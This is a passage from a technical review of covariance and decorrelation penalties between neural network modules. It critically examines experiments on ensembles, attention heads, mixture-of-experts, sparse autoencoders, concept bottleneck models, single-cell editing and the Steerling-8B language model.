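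It is less certain how much of the gain comes from finding the right modes. The clusters matched the true digits for 82% of the examples, compared with 56% for repeated clustering without the learned weights. For the dogs, whose modes were 20 breeds, the match was only 26%, but accuracy still rose by almost 13 points over training on labels alone. Part of that improvement may come from the method's reconstruction loss. Hu and Chen suggest that this loss is why the method sometimes outperformed a version given the true modes.

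## Experiments on unlabelled modules trained side by side

Funke and colleagues use labels to fix what each module represents, as do Hu and Chen. Many networks contain modules without such labels, and researchers penalise similarity between the modules' outputs in the hope that each will learn a different part of the task. Zero covariance between whole modules constrains the representations even less than zero covariance between single coordinates.

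### Three ways to divide four factors

Suppose there are four independent factors, $s_1$ to $s_4$, each with variance one, and two modules with two outputs each. If every factor has its own output, $s_1$ may share a module with $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_4$. The cross-covariance between the modules is zero in all three cases, so XCov does not favour any of these groupings, even if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are horizontal and vertical position, which most people would group together.

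The factors need not stay separate either. Let the modules output

$$a=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4\\ s_1+s_2-s_3-s_4\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}s_1-s_2+s_3-s_4\\ s_1-s_2-s_3+s_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every output depends on every factor, yet the cross-covariance is zero. A rotation in four dimensions has six angles. Two of them rotate the outputs within a module, the other four move content between modules, and none of them changes XCov. XCov also does not depend on the order of outputs within a module or the correlation between them, so a module's outputs could be swapped, or $s_1$ and $s_2$ replaced with $s_1$ and $s_1+s_2$, without changing XCov.

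Penalizing statistical dependence between the modules, as measured by HSIC for example, would exclude more solutions than a correlation penalty. If the mixture is linear and no factor is Gaussian, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that no factor can influence both modules when they are independent. But the modules are independent under all three divisions of the factors, so HSIC cannot distinguish between them. It also does not restrict mixing inside a module.

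### Networks in an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which helps only if the networks make different errors. Liu and Yao's *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) trains the networks together, with a penalty meant to encourage specialisation and cooperation. If network $i$ predicts $f_i$, the target is $t$ and the ensemble's average is $\bar f$, its loss is

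$$e_i=\tfrac12(f_i-t)^2+\lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)\sum_{j\neq i}(f_j-\bar f).$$

As Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) pointed out in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, the penalty equals $-(f_i-\bar f)^2$ because deviations from an average sum to zero. The penalty therefore rewards a network for differing from the average on each example. The method uses the gradient $(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)$.

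For example, let the target $t$ be 10 and let two networks predict 8 and 14, which average 11. With $\lambda=0$ the gradients are −2 and 4, and each network moves towards the target independently. With $\lambda=1$ both gradients are 1, the error of the average, so the ensemble trains as one large network. The individual predictions can then differ without affecting the ensemble's error, since $t+g$ and $t-g$ average to $t$ for any function $g$ of the input.

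Brown and colleagues tested the method on 6,912 chemical compounds, predicting a property related to how the body absorbs them. Twelve small networks had a mean squared error of 0.587 with the penalty and 0.769 without it. On Boston house prices, two other ways of building ensembles did better. A third dataset came from a known formula,

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)^2+10x_4+5x_5,$$

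plus noise and five irrelevant inputs. Its separate terms would have allowed a test of whether each network specialised in one of them, but the comparisons are of prediction error.

*Designing Neural Network Ensembles by Minimizing Mutual Information* examines which examples each network classifies correctly. This can show whether the networks specialise in different examples, but not whether they specialise in different factors. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) again aimed for accuracy and diversity in a later version for deep classifiers, *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*.

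All these networks learn from labels for the task, though not for the role of each network. Reeve and Brown (2015), in *Modular Autoencoders for Ensemble Feature Extraction*, removed the task labels too. They trained $M$ small autoencoders side by side, and if $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction from module $i$ and $\bar x$ the average reconstruction, the loss is

$$\frac1M\sum_i\lVert\hat x_i-x\rVert^2-\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_i\lVert\hat x_i-\bar x\rVert^2.$$

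The hope was that diverse reconstructions would capture different factors of variation. With $\lambda=0$ and linear modules, every module learns the same principal components. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is the reconstruction error of a single large autoencoder, so a rotation can mix hidden units from different modules, as in the four-factor example. With $\lambda>1$, the loss has no lower bound and can keep falling as the modules' reconstructions become more different and less accurate.

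Reeve and Brown trained ten modules of ten units each on six image collections, gave each module a nearest-neighbour classifier, and let the classifiers vote. As $\lambda$ rose from zero, the error of the vote fell well below that of autoencoders trained separately on random resamples of the data, then rose again near 1. Individual modules became less accurate on average, but distance correlation between them fell, so the vote improved because the modules made different errors. Reeve and Brown measured accuracy and diversity but did not test whether any module had isolated a factor, although one collection consisted of rotated digits, where the angle was an obvious factor to look for.

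### Attention heads

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains groups of modules called *attention heads*. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words of a sentence and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from them, called values. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, trained translation models with an added reward for differences among the $H$ heads. The most successful version compares their outputs $O^i$:

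$$D=-\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{O^i\cdot O^j}{\lVert O^i\rVert\,\lVert O^j\rVert}.$$

Two other versions of the term compare the heads' values and the positions they attend to. On Chinese–English translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 24.13 without any of these terms. It rose to 24.78 with the output term, 24.64 with the value term, 24.42 with the position term and 24.60 with all three. For English–German, the output term raised BLEU from 27.64 to 28.51.

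It is less clear that the gain came from removing overlap. Li and colleagues measured the diversity of the heads' outputs as $e^{D}$, which rose from 0.881 to 0.997, and took the higher value to mean that the heads had become almost perpendicular. But the printed formula includes each head's similarity to itself, so eight perpendicular heads would score $e^{-1/8}=0.882$. The ordinary model's eight heads scored 0.881, so they were already perpendicular on average. A score of 0.997 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.14 between different heads, which means they pointed partly in opposite directions.

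The output term also left the attended positions as similar as before. Li and colleagues measured translation quality and diversity but did not examine whether any head represented a particular property of the sentence.

Perpendicular outputs can carry the same content, as with the orthogonality term of Mai and Han. If one head outputs $(c,d)$ and another outputs $(-d,c)$, the next layer can undo the rearrangement, so the network can compute the same function as with two identical heads.

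### Experts and the faithfulness of explanations

In a *mixture-of-experts* network, a router gives each expert a weight for every input, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. Sparse versions run only the few experts with the highest weights. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether less similar experts lead to more faithful explanations. An explanation here ranks the input features by importance, and it is faithful if the top-ranked features drive the prediction.

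The main network takes inputs of several types, such as text and images. It has one expert for what each type alone contributes, one for information that the types share and one for information that only their combination provides. To encourage these roles, training replaces one type of input with noise, and extra loss terms compare each expert's output before and after. The experts therefore have assigned roles, although no labels specify what they should represent.

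Kim and colleagues added one of three penalties to this loss. For a pair of experts with $D$ outputs each, let $z$ and $z'$ be their outputs for one example, let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the tables of outputs over the batch after subtracting the means, and let $C_{ab}$ be the correlation between output $a$ of one expert and output $b$ of the other. The penalties, averaged over all pairs of experts, are

$$\text{cosine:}\quad \frac1N\sum_n\Big(\frac{z_n\cdot z_n'}{\lVert z_n\rVert\lVert z_n'\rVert}\Big)^2,\qquad \text{CKA:}\quad \frac{\lVert Z^{\top}Z'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^{\top}Z\rVert_F\,\lVert Z'^{\top}Z'\rVert_F},$$

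$$\text{Barlow-style:}\quad \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}C_{ab}^2.$$

The linear form of centred kernel alignment (CKA) used here is a rescaled XCov. The Barlow-style penalty leaves out pairs of outputs with the same index. Barlow Twins has a separate term for those pairs, but this penalty does not.

The three penalties can disagree completely. In the table, one expert outputs the factors $(s_1,s_2)$, and all four factors are independent standard Gaussians.

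| Output of the other expert | Cosine | CKA | Barlow-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s_1,s_2)$, an exact copy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(-s_2,s_1)$, a rearranged copy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(s_3,s_4)$, different factors | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only CKA distinguishes both copies from the expert with different factors. As the number of outputs grows, the cosine penalty for independent experts approaches zero, but it never falls below the value for a rearranged copy.

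The experiments used screenshots and wireframes of app interfaces (ENRICO), hospital records (MIMIC-IV), and film plots with posters (MMIMDb). To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues masked the 5% to 25% of features that the explanation ranked highest and recorded how far the model's score for its prediction fell. They subtracted how far the score fell when they masked random features instead. The table gives this difference, followed by the average CKA between experts.

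| Data | No penalty | Cosine | CKA | Barlow-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENRICO | 13.2 / 0.480 | 22.4 / 0.206 | 29.1 / 0.050 | 22.7 / 0.234 |
| MIMIC-IV | 3.3 / 0.434 | 5.6 / 0.326 | 8.8 / 0.303 | 5.3 / 0.128 |
| MMIMDb | 20.4 / 0.155 | 27.1 / 0.095 | 24.7 / 0.124 | 24.8 / 0.002 |

The gap widened in every case, as it did in a companion test that kept only the top-ranked features. Average predictive performance stayed within two percentage points of the original. The low CKA in the last column also means the Barlow-style penalty did not produce copies in practice.

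The size of the improvement is uncertain. Kim and colleagues chose each penalty's weight from 18 values using the same faithfulness gap, measured on validation data, while the network without a penalty had no such weight to tune. They ran three seeds, and the spread for CKA on ENRICO was 11.4. Less overlap also did not reliably mean more faithfulness. On the hospital records, the Barlow-style penalty left the least overlap but gave the smallest gain. Kim and colleagues also conclude that separation alone does not determine faithfulness.

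An ablation on ENRICO comes closer to testing modules without roles. Without the role losses, the CKA penalty raised the gap only from 16.5 to 17.5, and the companion measure fell from 13.5 to 10.0. With them, the penalty raised the gap from 13.2 to 29.1. This suggests that the penalty mainly sharpens a division created by other losses. But in a standard sparse mixture of experts with no assigned roles, the same penalty raised the gap from 20.2 to 29.0, so the evidence is mixed.

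The study came closest to a recovery test with synthetic data in which the answer depended on one of two input types, on information shared by both, or on their combination, as in an exclusive-or. Kim and colleagues measured the average routing weight of the expert with the matching role.

| What determines the answer | No penalty | CKA penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First input only | 30.7% | 41.6% |
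| Second input only | 22.2% | 33.0% |
| Combination of the inputs | 16.1% | 27.0% |
| Shared information | 26.2% | 39.6% |

With four experts, equal weights would give each one 25%. The penalty helped every time, but the matching expert still received less than half of the weight. The loss had also defined the tested roles in advance, and no one tested whether the experts' outputs matched the variables that generated the data.

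### What routing and architecture can separate

Several other recent methods penalise experts' outputs. *Enhancing CTR Prediction with De-correlated Expert Networks* (2025) predicts clicks and penalises the whole table of correlations between each pair of experts, so exact copies do incur a penalty. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that experts can minimise an earlier orthogonality loss by shrinking their outputs to zero, so it rescales the outputs first.

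*Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (2026) uses a squared-cosine penalty and supports it with a theorem about the router. If two experts give the same output, shifting weight from one to the other leaves the model's output unchanged, so the data cannot determine the weights. The data do determine them when the experts' outputs differ enough. The theorem takes those outputs as given and does not address what they represent. The paper treats specialisation as an empirical question.

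A router can separate experts without a correlation penalty. *SPHERE* (2026) shows that two experts in a sparse network are coupled only when both are active on the same examples. A covariance penalty could even work against a clean division, because two experts that each output 1 on their own half of the inputs and 0 on the other half have a correlation of −1. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder with no correlation penalty between experts. Its extra loss terms spread the inputs evenly among the experts and make each routing decision more definite.

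Experts can divide the inputs among themselves without separating the factors. For example, four experts might specialise in large shapes on the left, large shapes on the right, small shapes on the left and small shapes on the right. Each would have a clear speciality, but that speciality would depend on both size and position.

The decoder's architecture can also separate the modules, as in the additive decoder of Fan and colleagues. They proved that if the true process is also additive and each observed variable depends on only one latent variable, the data and the known states together determine which observed variables belong to the same module. They tested this on synthetic data with known modules, so the test does measure recovery, but the separation comes from the decoder and the changes over time.

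### Weights and directions instead of outputs

Some penalties compare the weights of modules, which do not depend on the data. Hyunjun Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, flattened each expert's weight matrix into one long vector and penalised the squared cosine between these vectors. This constrains much less than it seems to. Take the matrices

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

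As vectors they are perpendicular, but for the input $(1,0)$ they give identical outputs.

Kim trained a language model with 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer on short stories. Without the penalty, the average squared cosine was 0.0005 between the experts' weights and 0.57 between the outputs of experts active together. At the strongest setting, the average for the weights rose to 0.0028, the opposite of the intended effect, and the average for the outputs was 0.56. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5.94 without the penalty and 6.00 with a weak one, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

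Kim's experiment is a weak test of what such a penalty could achieve, because the weights were almost perpendicular from the start. At the weak setting, the penalty would have added only about 0.000015 per layer to a loss of about 1.8. The experiment is better evidence that nearly perpendicular weights do not imply separate outputs. Kim measured overlap and prediction error but did not measure what the experts represented.

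The same distinction applies to *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input as a weighted sum of feature directions. It has far more features than the input has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the squared inner products between these directions, so that a user can change one feature with less effect on the others. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one feature's encoder weights and another's decoder direction, to make it less likely that several features represent the same concept, such as "dog".

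Two features with perpendicular directions may still be active on exactly the same inputs. A penalty on directions therefore allows correlated features, whereas a penalty on activations would reduce their correlation even when the features are correct. The penalty on directions does assume that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which provides synthetic data with known feature directions, notes that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

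*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features in toy models, where those features are known. Autoencoders that allowed too many or too few active features mixed correlated true features together. The average similarity between the autoencoders' learned directions was lowest when the number of active features was right. The paper used this similarity to choose the number of active features, not as a training penalty.

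Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, does penalise correlations between activations. The model is a single layer whose outputs $d_j$ measure how badly each unit matches the input, and the loss is

$$-\log\sum_j e^{-d_j}-\lambda_v\sum_j\log\mathrm{Var}(d_j)+\lambda_c\lVert\mathrm{Corr}(d)-I\rVert_F^2.$$

The gradient of the left-hand term for unit $j$ is $e^{-d_j}/\sum_k e^{-d_k}$, the unit's share of responsibility for the input. If two units have distances of 1 and 3, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so training adjusts the closer unit about seven times as strongly as the other. This competition makes the units specialise. The other two terms prevent constant and duplicate units, as in VICReg.

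In a small number of trials, a classifier trained on the resulting features reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder with twice as many parameters. The features resembled whole digits. Such a feature is specialised, but it combines a digit's shape, slant and stroke width rather than isolating any of them.

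## Experiments in which labels fix one part of the representation

Many experiments with correlation penalties train one module to predict labels. A second module can hold whatever else the network needs, usually to reconstruct the input, and the penalty discourages correlation between the two. This is easier than separating modules without labels.

If labels train one module to output $s_1$ and $s_2$, two of the four independent factors from the previous section, only one of the six rotation angles that left XCov unchanged remains, and it mixes $s_3$ with $s_4$ inside the free module. Any linear trace of $s_1$ or $s_2$ in the free module now makes that module covary with the labelled one, even if all the factors are Gaussian. The penalty therefore only has to keep known information out of the free module, without having to discover a factor.

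For class labels, the covariance has a simple meaning. If class $k$ has probability $p_k$ and the labelled module predicts it perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb 1[y=k],\,z\big)=p_k\big(\mathbb E[z\mid y=k]-\mathbb E[z]\big).$$

The penalty is therefore zero when the free output $z$ has the same average in every class, even if the classes differ in other ways. Suppose a free coordinate is 1 for every cat and either 0 or 2, equally often, for dogs. Its average is 1 for both animals, so the covariance is zero, but the animal can always be told from the coordinate's value.

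### Digits and faces

Cheung and colleagues gave the encoder ten class outputs and two free coordinates for the handwritten digits of MNIST. After training, they varied one free coordinate at a time and decoded the result for each of the ten digits. The same value produced a similar writing style, such as the same slant, in every digit.

This is reasonable evidence that the free coordinates held style, but the penalty may not be the cause, because Cheung and colleagues reliably got the same result without it. A decoder that already receives the class gains little from a second copy, and two coordinates have little capacity to store one. On faces, they also found the penalty unnecessary with fewer than ten free coordinates, although training then converged much less easily.

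The penalty mattered when the representation had many free coordinates. The Toronto Faces Database has 102,236 images, of which 4,178 have one of seven expression labels, and the network trained on it had 793 free coordinates. Cheung and colleagues encoded a test face, changed the expression label and decoded the result. With the penalty, the expression changed and the person's other features stayed largely the same. Without it, changing the label had no effect on the image, because the free coordinates also carried the expression.

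That comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, but the evidence is a figure with a handful of faces. Cheung and colleagues did not use the database's 3,784 identity labels, which might have helped measure whether the edited faces kept their identity.

Their third dataset, Multi-PIE, contains images of 337 people, and they used its labels for 13 camera positions and 19 lighting conditions. When they changed the camera position for people absent from the training set, the generated images were blurry but preserved shirt colour, hairstyle and skin tone. These properties all shared the 793 free coordinates, and the penalty did not separate them from each other.

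### Distance covariance against XCov

Song and colleagues also found that two free coordinates separated digit style from class without a penalty, though they separated stroke thickness less well. The version without a penalty failed on the CelebA faces, which have 40 labelled attributes.

They changed two other parts of the design. Their decoder receives the encoder's own attribute predictions instead of the true labels, and their reconstruction loss also rewards structural similarity between images. When both designs used XCov, the older one often damaged a person's identity while adding blond hair, and the new one did not. Some of the improvement in the edited faces therefore came from changes unrelated to the penalty.

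To compare XCov with distance covariance, Song and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise an attribute in real photographs. They then took test faces that lacked the attribute, added it, and counted how often the classifier missed it. Distance covariance gave fewer errors, which they attributed to the fact that it can detect nonlinear dependence.

This explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. Both penalties had the same weight, but they have different scales and respond differently when outputs shrink, so one may have affected training more than the other. The test also measures how visible the new attribute is, not whether the rest of the face stayed the same. Errors also fell when Song and colleagues exaggerated the attribute. Reconstruction error was almost identical, at 0.1066 for XCov and 0.1078 for distance covariance.

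### Body shape and pose

A computed quantity can take the place of human labels. In *Geometric Disentanglement for Generative Latent Shape Models*, Aumentado-Armstrong, Tsogkas and colleagues (2019) tried to separate a body's intrinsic shape from its pose, given only points on its surface. They trained one group of coordinates to predict the body's *Laplace–Beltrami spectrum*, a list of numbers that depends on distances along the surface. Bending a surface without stretching it leaves the spectrum unchanged, so raising an arm has little effect on it.

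Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no annotation. But the spectrum does the same job as a label, since it determines what one of the two groups must contain. The pose group has no such target and holds what the decoder still needs. (A third group handles rotation of the whole body.)

The model combines three penalties between groups: total correlation, the sum of absolute covariances, and a Jacobian penalty. For the last one, the model decodes a shape, encodes it again, and measures how much changing one group alters the re-encoded value of another:

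$$\max_{g\neq g'}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\hat\mu_g}{\partial\mu_{g'}}\right\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\mu_{g'}$ is the original mean of one group and $\hat\mu_g$ the re-encoded mean of another.

On MNIST digits converted to surfaces, a strong total-correlation penalty also lowered the covariance and the Jacobian term. The covariance and Jacobian penalties each lowered their own term but had little effect on the other's or on total correlation. This fits the theory, since covariance detects only linear relations and the Jacobian only local ones. However, the models with a strong total-correlation penalty reconstructed the digits worst.

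Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues used each group to search for similar shapes among animals and people generated from known parameters. In the table, random retrieval would give an error of 1.

| Coordinates used for the search | Animals: body error | Animals: pose error | People: body error | People: pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.743 | 0.983 | 0.922 | 0.726 |
| Intrinsic shape | 0.645 | 0.993 | 0.928 | 0.947 |
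| Pose | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.709 |

The pose group carried almost no information about the body, as intended. For animals, it also carried almost no information about pose, so part of the apparent separation comes from missing content. Removing the covariance and Jacobian penalties improved some of the desired matches, but the groups then carried more of the information they were meant to exclude. Every model in this retrieval test kept the total-correlation penalty, so the results don't show what a covariance penalty would achieve on its own.

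### Leakage in concept models

Labelled modules have another use in *concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's bill shape and breast colour, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A user can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

The design works badly when the list of concepts is incomplete. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a concept bottleneck model identified 69.6% of birds with 112 concepts and 47.9% with 22. A common remedy is to add a *residual*, an unconstrained module that also feeds the final prediction. But the residual can also carry the labelled concepts, and correcting a concept may then have little effect.

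Researchers can measure this leakage by training a classifier to predict a concept from the residual, or by correcting the concepts and recording how the final prediction changes. Enrico Parisini and colleagues proposed scores based on mutual information in 2025. The tests can disagree, because a residual may contain information about a concept even if the final predictor doesn't use that information.

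Leakage can also occur without a residual. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found that it persists even when the concepts are decorrelated. A concept's output is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry other information. For instance, a model might output 0.91 for "striped" when the animal is in a forest and 0.97 when it is on a plain. Decorrelating the concept outputs doesn't limit what each one reveals about the habitat.

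In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Renos Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) compared whitening, a cross-correlation penalty and a penalty on estimated mutual information as ways to separate the concepts from the residual. They tested how each affected accuracy and the model's response to corrected concepts. The second test matters because low covariance does not guarantee that a correction will work.

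### Editing single cells

*Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of a covariance penalty in this setting. It introduces scCBGM, which predicts what a cell's gene activity would be if one property of the cell were different. A variational autoencoder computes a latent vector $h$ for the cell. One network turns $h$ into concepts such as cell type and drug treatment, and another turns it into a free module $u$ of 128 coordinates. To edit a cell, the model changes a concept, keeps $u$ fixed and decodes.

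The penalty is, up to a constant, XCov between the concept outputs and $u$. A rectified linear unit at the end of the free module does not in general stop the module from shrinking towards zero, although Andersson and colleagues argue that it does. Halving the unit's input halves its output, so the module can still shrink and the decoder can compensate.

Their argument that the penalty separates the two modules is local. Let $J_u$ and $J_c$ contain the rates at which $u$ and the concept outputs $\hat c$ change with $h$ at its average value, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of $h$. Replacing both networks with straight-line approximations at that point gives

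$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,\hat c)\approx J_u\,\Sigma\,J_c^{\top}.$$

If the penalty brings this to zero, the changes in $u$ and $\hat c$ caused by small random changes in $h$ around its average are uncorrelated. The argument also assumes that each network's average output is close to its output at the average $h$. It doesn't cover nonlinear dependence further from that average, such as when a free coordinate is 1 for untreated cells and either 0 or 2 for treated ones.

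Andersson and colleagues also give a proof that, with unlimited data, the edited cells approach the correct average result. The proof assumes that all variation outside the concepts is independent of them, that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the data and learns to predict the concepts correctly, and that the edited concept values occur in training. It then takes an equation that holds for observed cells and substitutes different concept values.

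That substitution is valid only if $u$ doesn't reveal the concepts. Otherwise the decoder could take the treatment from $u$, ignore the concept and still reconstruct every observed cell. Editing the concept would then have no effect. Andersson and colleagues rely on the penalty to select a $u$ without leakage, but zero covariance doesn't guarantee this.

The independence assumption is more plausible for an assigned treatment than for a biological property. The main dataset contains blood cells that were either treated with the immune signal interferon-β or left untreated. Most subtypes occur in broadly similar numbers in both conditions, but one subtype of monocyte has 9 untreated cells and 497 treated ones.

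An ablation on these blood cells tested the penalty. The model had to predict treated cells of a subtype whose treated examples were missing from the training data. The score is the distance between the predicted and real populations, divided by the distance between the real population and its closest match in the training data. A score below 1 means the prediction was closer to the real population than that match was. The table gives averages over 14 subtypes. *Skip connections* feed the concepts into every layer of the decoder. The cosine penalty is the one that earlier models of this kind used.

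| Output for each concept | Skip connections | No penalty | Cosine | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | yes | 3.68 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| One number | no | 4.04 | 2.27 | 0.56 |
| A vector | yes | 4.25 | 4.36 | 5.67 |
| A vector | no | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.31 |

When each concept has a single number, the covariance penalty makes a large difference. With skip connections, it improved the average for all 14 subtypes and raised the number of subtypes scoring below 1 from 4 to 11. When each concept has a vector, the penalty helped slightly without skip connections and did harm with them. This may be because a vector has more room for information besides the concept, which the penalty does not remove. The average was slightly better without skip connections, although the paper says the experiment confirms the need for them.

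A real cell can't be measured both with and without treatment, so this score compares populations. Simulated cells allow an exact comparison, and there the errors of all eight designs were within about 1.2% of each other. Each design had either the cosine or the covariance penalty, so this test can't show what happens without a penalty.

Andersson and colleagues also looked for leakage with a linear classifier that predicted treatment from $u$. They report its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random treated cell above a random untreated one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.999 when treatment was not among the model's concepts and 0.558 when it was. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because it also adds or removes the concept itself. A linear classifier would also miss the leakage in the 0-or-2 coordinate, where its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

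A test of the edited cells is more persuasive. When Andersson and colleagues switched the treatment concept on, a separate classifier's average score for treatment rose from at most 0.022 to 1.000 in every cell type, while scores for the cell type changed by less than 0.05. The decoder was therefore using the concept.

### Modelling the dependence instead of removing it

Marcou and colleagues take the opposite approach in their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models, or Res-SCBMs. For each input, the model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts and the residual, including the covariance between them. When a user corrects the concepts, the model updates its expectation of the residual:

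$$\mu_r\;\rightarrow\;\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\big(c^{\mathrm{new}}-\mu_c\big).$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the predicted means, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the covariance among the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance between the residual and the concepts. All are on the log-odds scale.

Suppose the model gives "striped" a log-odds of −1 (a probability of 27%) with variance 1, and a residual variable has a log-odds of 0.5 (62%) and a covariance of 0.6 with "striped". If a user's correction raises "striped" to 95%, its log-odds become 2.94, and the residual's rise by $0.6\times3.94\approx2.37$ to 2.87, or about 95%. If the covariance were zero, the residual would not change. Marcou and colleagues want the residual to depend on the concepts without copying them.

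The model does penalize dependence through one loss term, which shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix and so encourages each variable to depend directly on only a few others. Another term trains the model to predict correctly after all the concepts have been corrected and the residual updated.

Adding the residual restored most of the accuracy lost to missing concepts. The animal data had 9 of their original 85 concepts.

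| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only, predicted separately | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concepts only, predicted jointly | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Res-SCBM without correction training | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

When every bird concept was corrected, the full model's accuracy exceeded 90%. A linear classifier given the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual was supplying information beyond the concepts.

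In a stress test with 500 residual variables and no correction training, correcting the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. Cheung and colleagues found a similar effect on faces, where a large free module without a penalty made the decoder ignore the labelled one. With correction training, the model responded to corrections about as strongly with 500 residual variables as with 20. A correlation penalty is meant to remove concept information from the free module, whereas correction training gets the predictor to use the concepts even if some of that information stays there.

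It is less clear how much the learned covariance contributes, because Marcou and colleagues did not test correction training with the covariance between concepts and residual fixed at zero, or compare their model with one that uses a decorrelation penalty. They also note that concepts and residuals may vary together across images but have little covariance for any single image, in which case a correction barely changes the residual.

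The two models also use interventions for different purposes. In a Res-SCBM, an intervention corrects the model's mistake about an unchanged image, so learning that a bird's breast is yellow is a good reason to revise a guess about related features. In scCBGM, an intervention simulates how the same cell would look after a change, so properties unaffected by the change should stay as they were.

In the second use, editing a concept can also change factors correlated with it. Suppose a concept $c$ and another factor $s$ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and neither causes the other. A linear free coordinate that is uncorrelated with $c$ must be proportional to $s-0.8c$. If an edit raises $c$ by 1 and keeps that coordinate fixed, the decoded $s$ rises by 0.8, although the edit was supposed to leave $s$ unchanged.

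## Measurements on a language model with eight billion parameters

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has used a covariance penalty to separate labelled from unlabelled concepts in Steerling-8B, a large language model it released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training and reports the penalty's value at several stages.

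### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state. An ordinary language model passes this vector straight to an output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j.$$

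The vector $\hat k$ contains the 33,732 known concepts, each with a learned direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The vector $\hat u$ has the same form and contains 101,196 unknown concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two vectors don't account for.

An automated annotator labels the known concepts by marking the topics and tone of short passages. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the activations at the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For instance, activations of 0.2 and 0.5 give $1-0.8\times0.5=0.6$.

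The unknown concepts have no labels. Training pushes $\hat u$ towards the hidden state minus the known part that the labels imply, so that little is left for the residual.

Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and a residual. This sum is exact even if the parts overlap completely. The penalty is meant to prevent the leakage described in the previous section, where the unknown concepts repeat information already in the known ones.

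### The independence loss

Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ be the tables of $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ over the $M$ hidden tokens in a batch, after subtracting the means, and let $d$ be the width of the hidden state. The penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\,\lVert\Psi^{\top}\Phi\rVert_F^2 .$$

Madsen and colleagues use a rescaled XCov, which they call the independence loss. They took it from *scCBGM* (2026), Andersson and colleagues' single-cell model.

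The penalty's gradient reaches only the network that computes the unknown concepts. Training treats the known representation $\hat k$ as fixed, probably because labels already determine what it should contain. If the gradient also reached the network that computes $\hat k$, training could lower the covariance by distorting or shrinking the known concepts.

This protection limits what the penalty can do. The penalty does not change the hidden state, so any information it removes from $\hat u$ moves into the residual $\varepsilon$. The output layer still receives that information, except when training randomly drops part of the residual.

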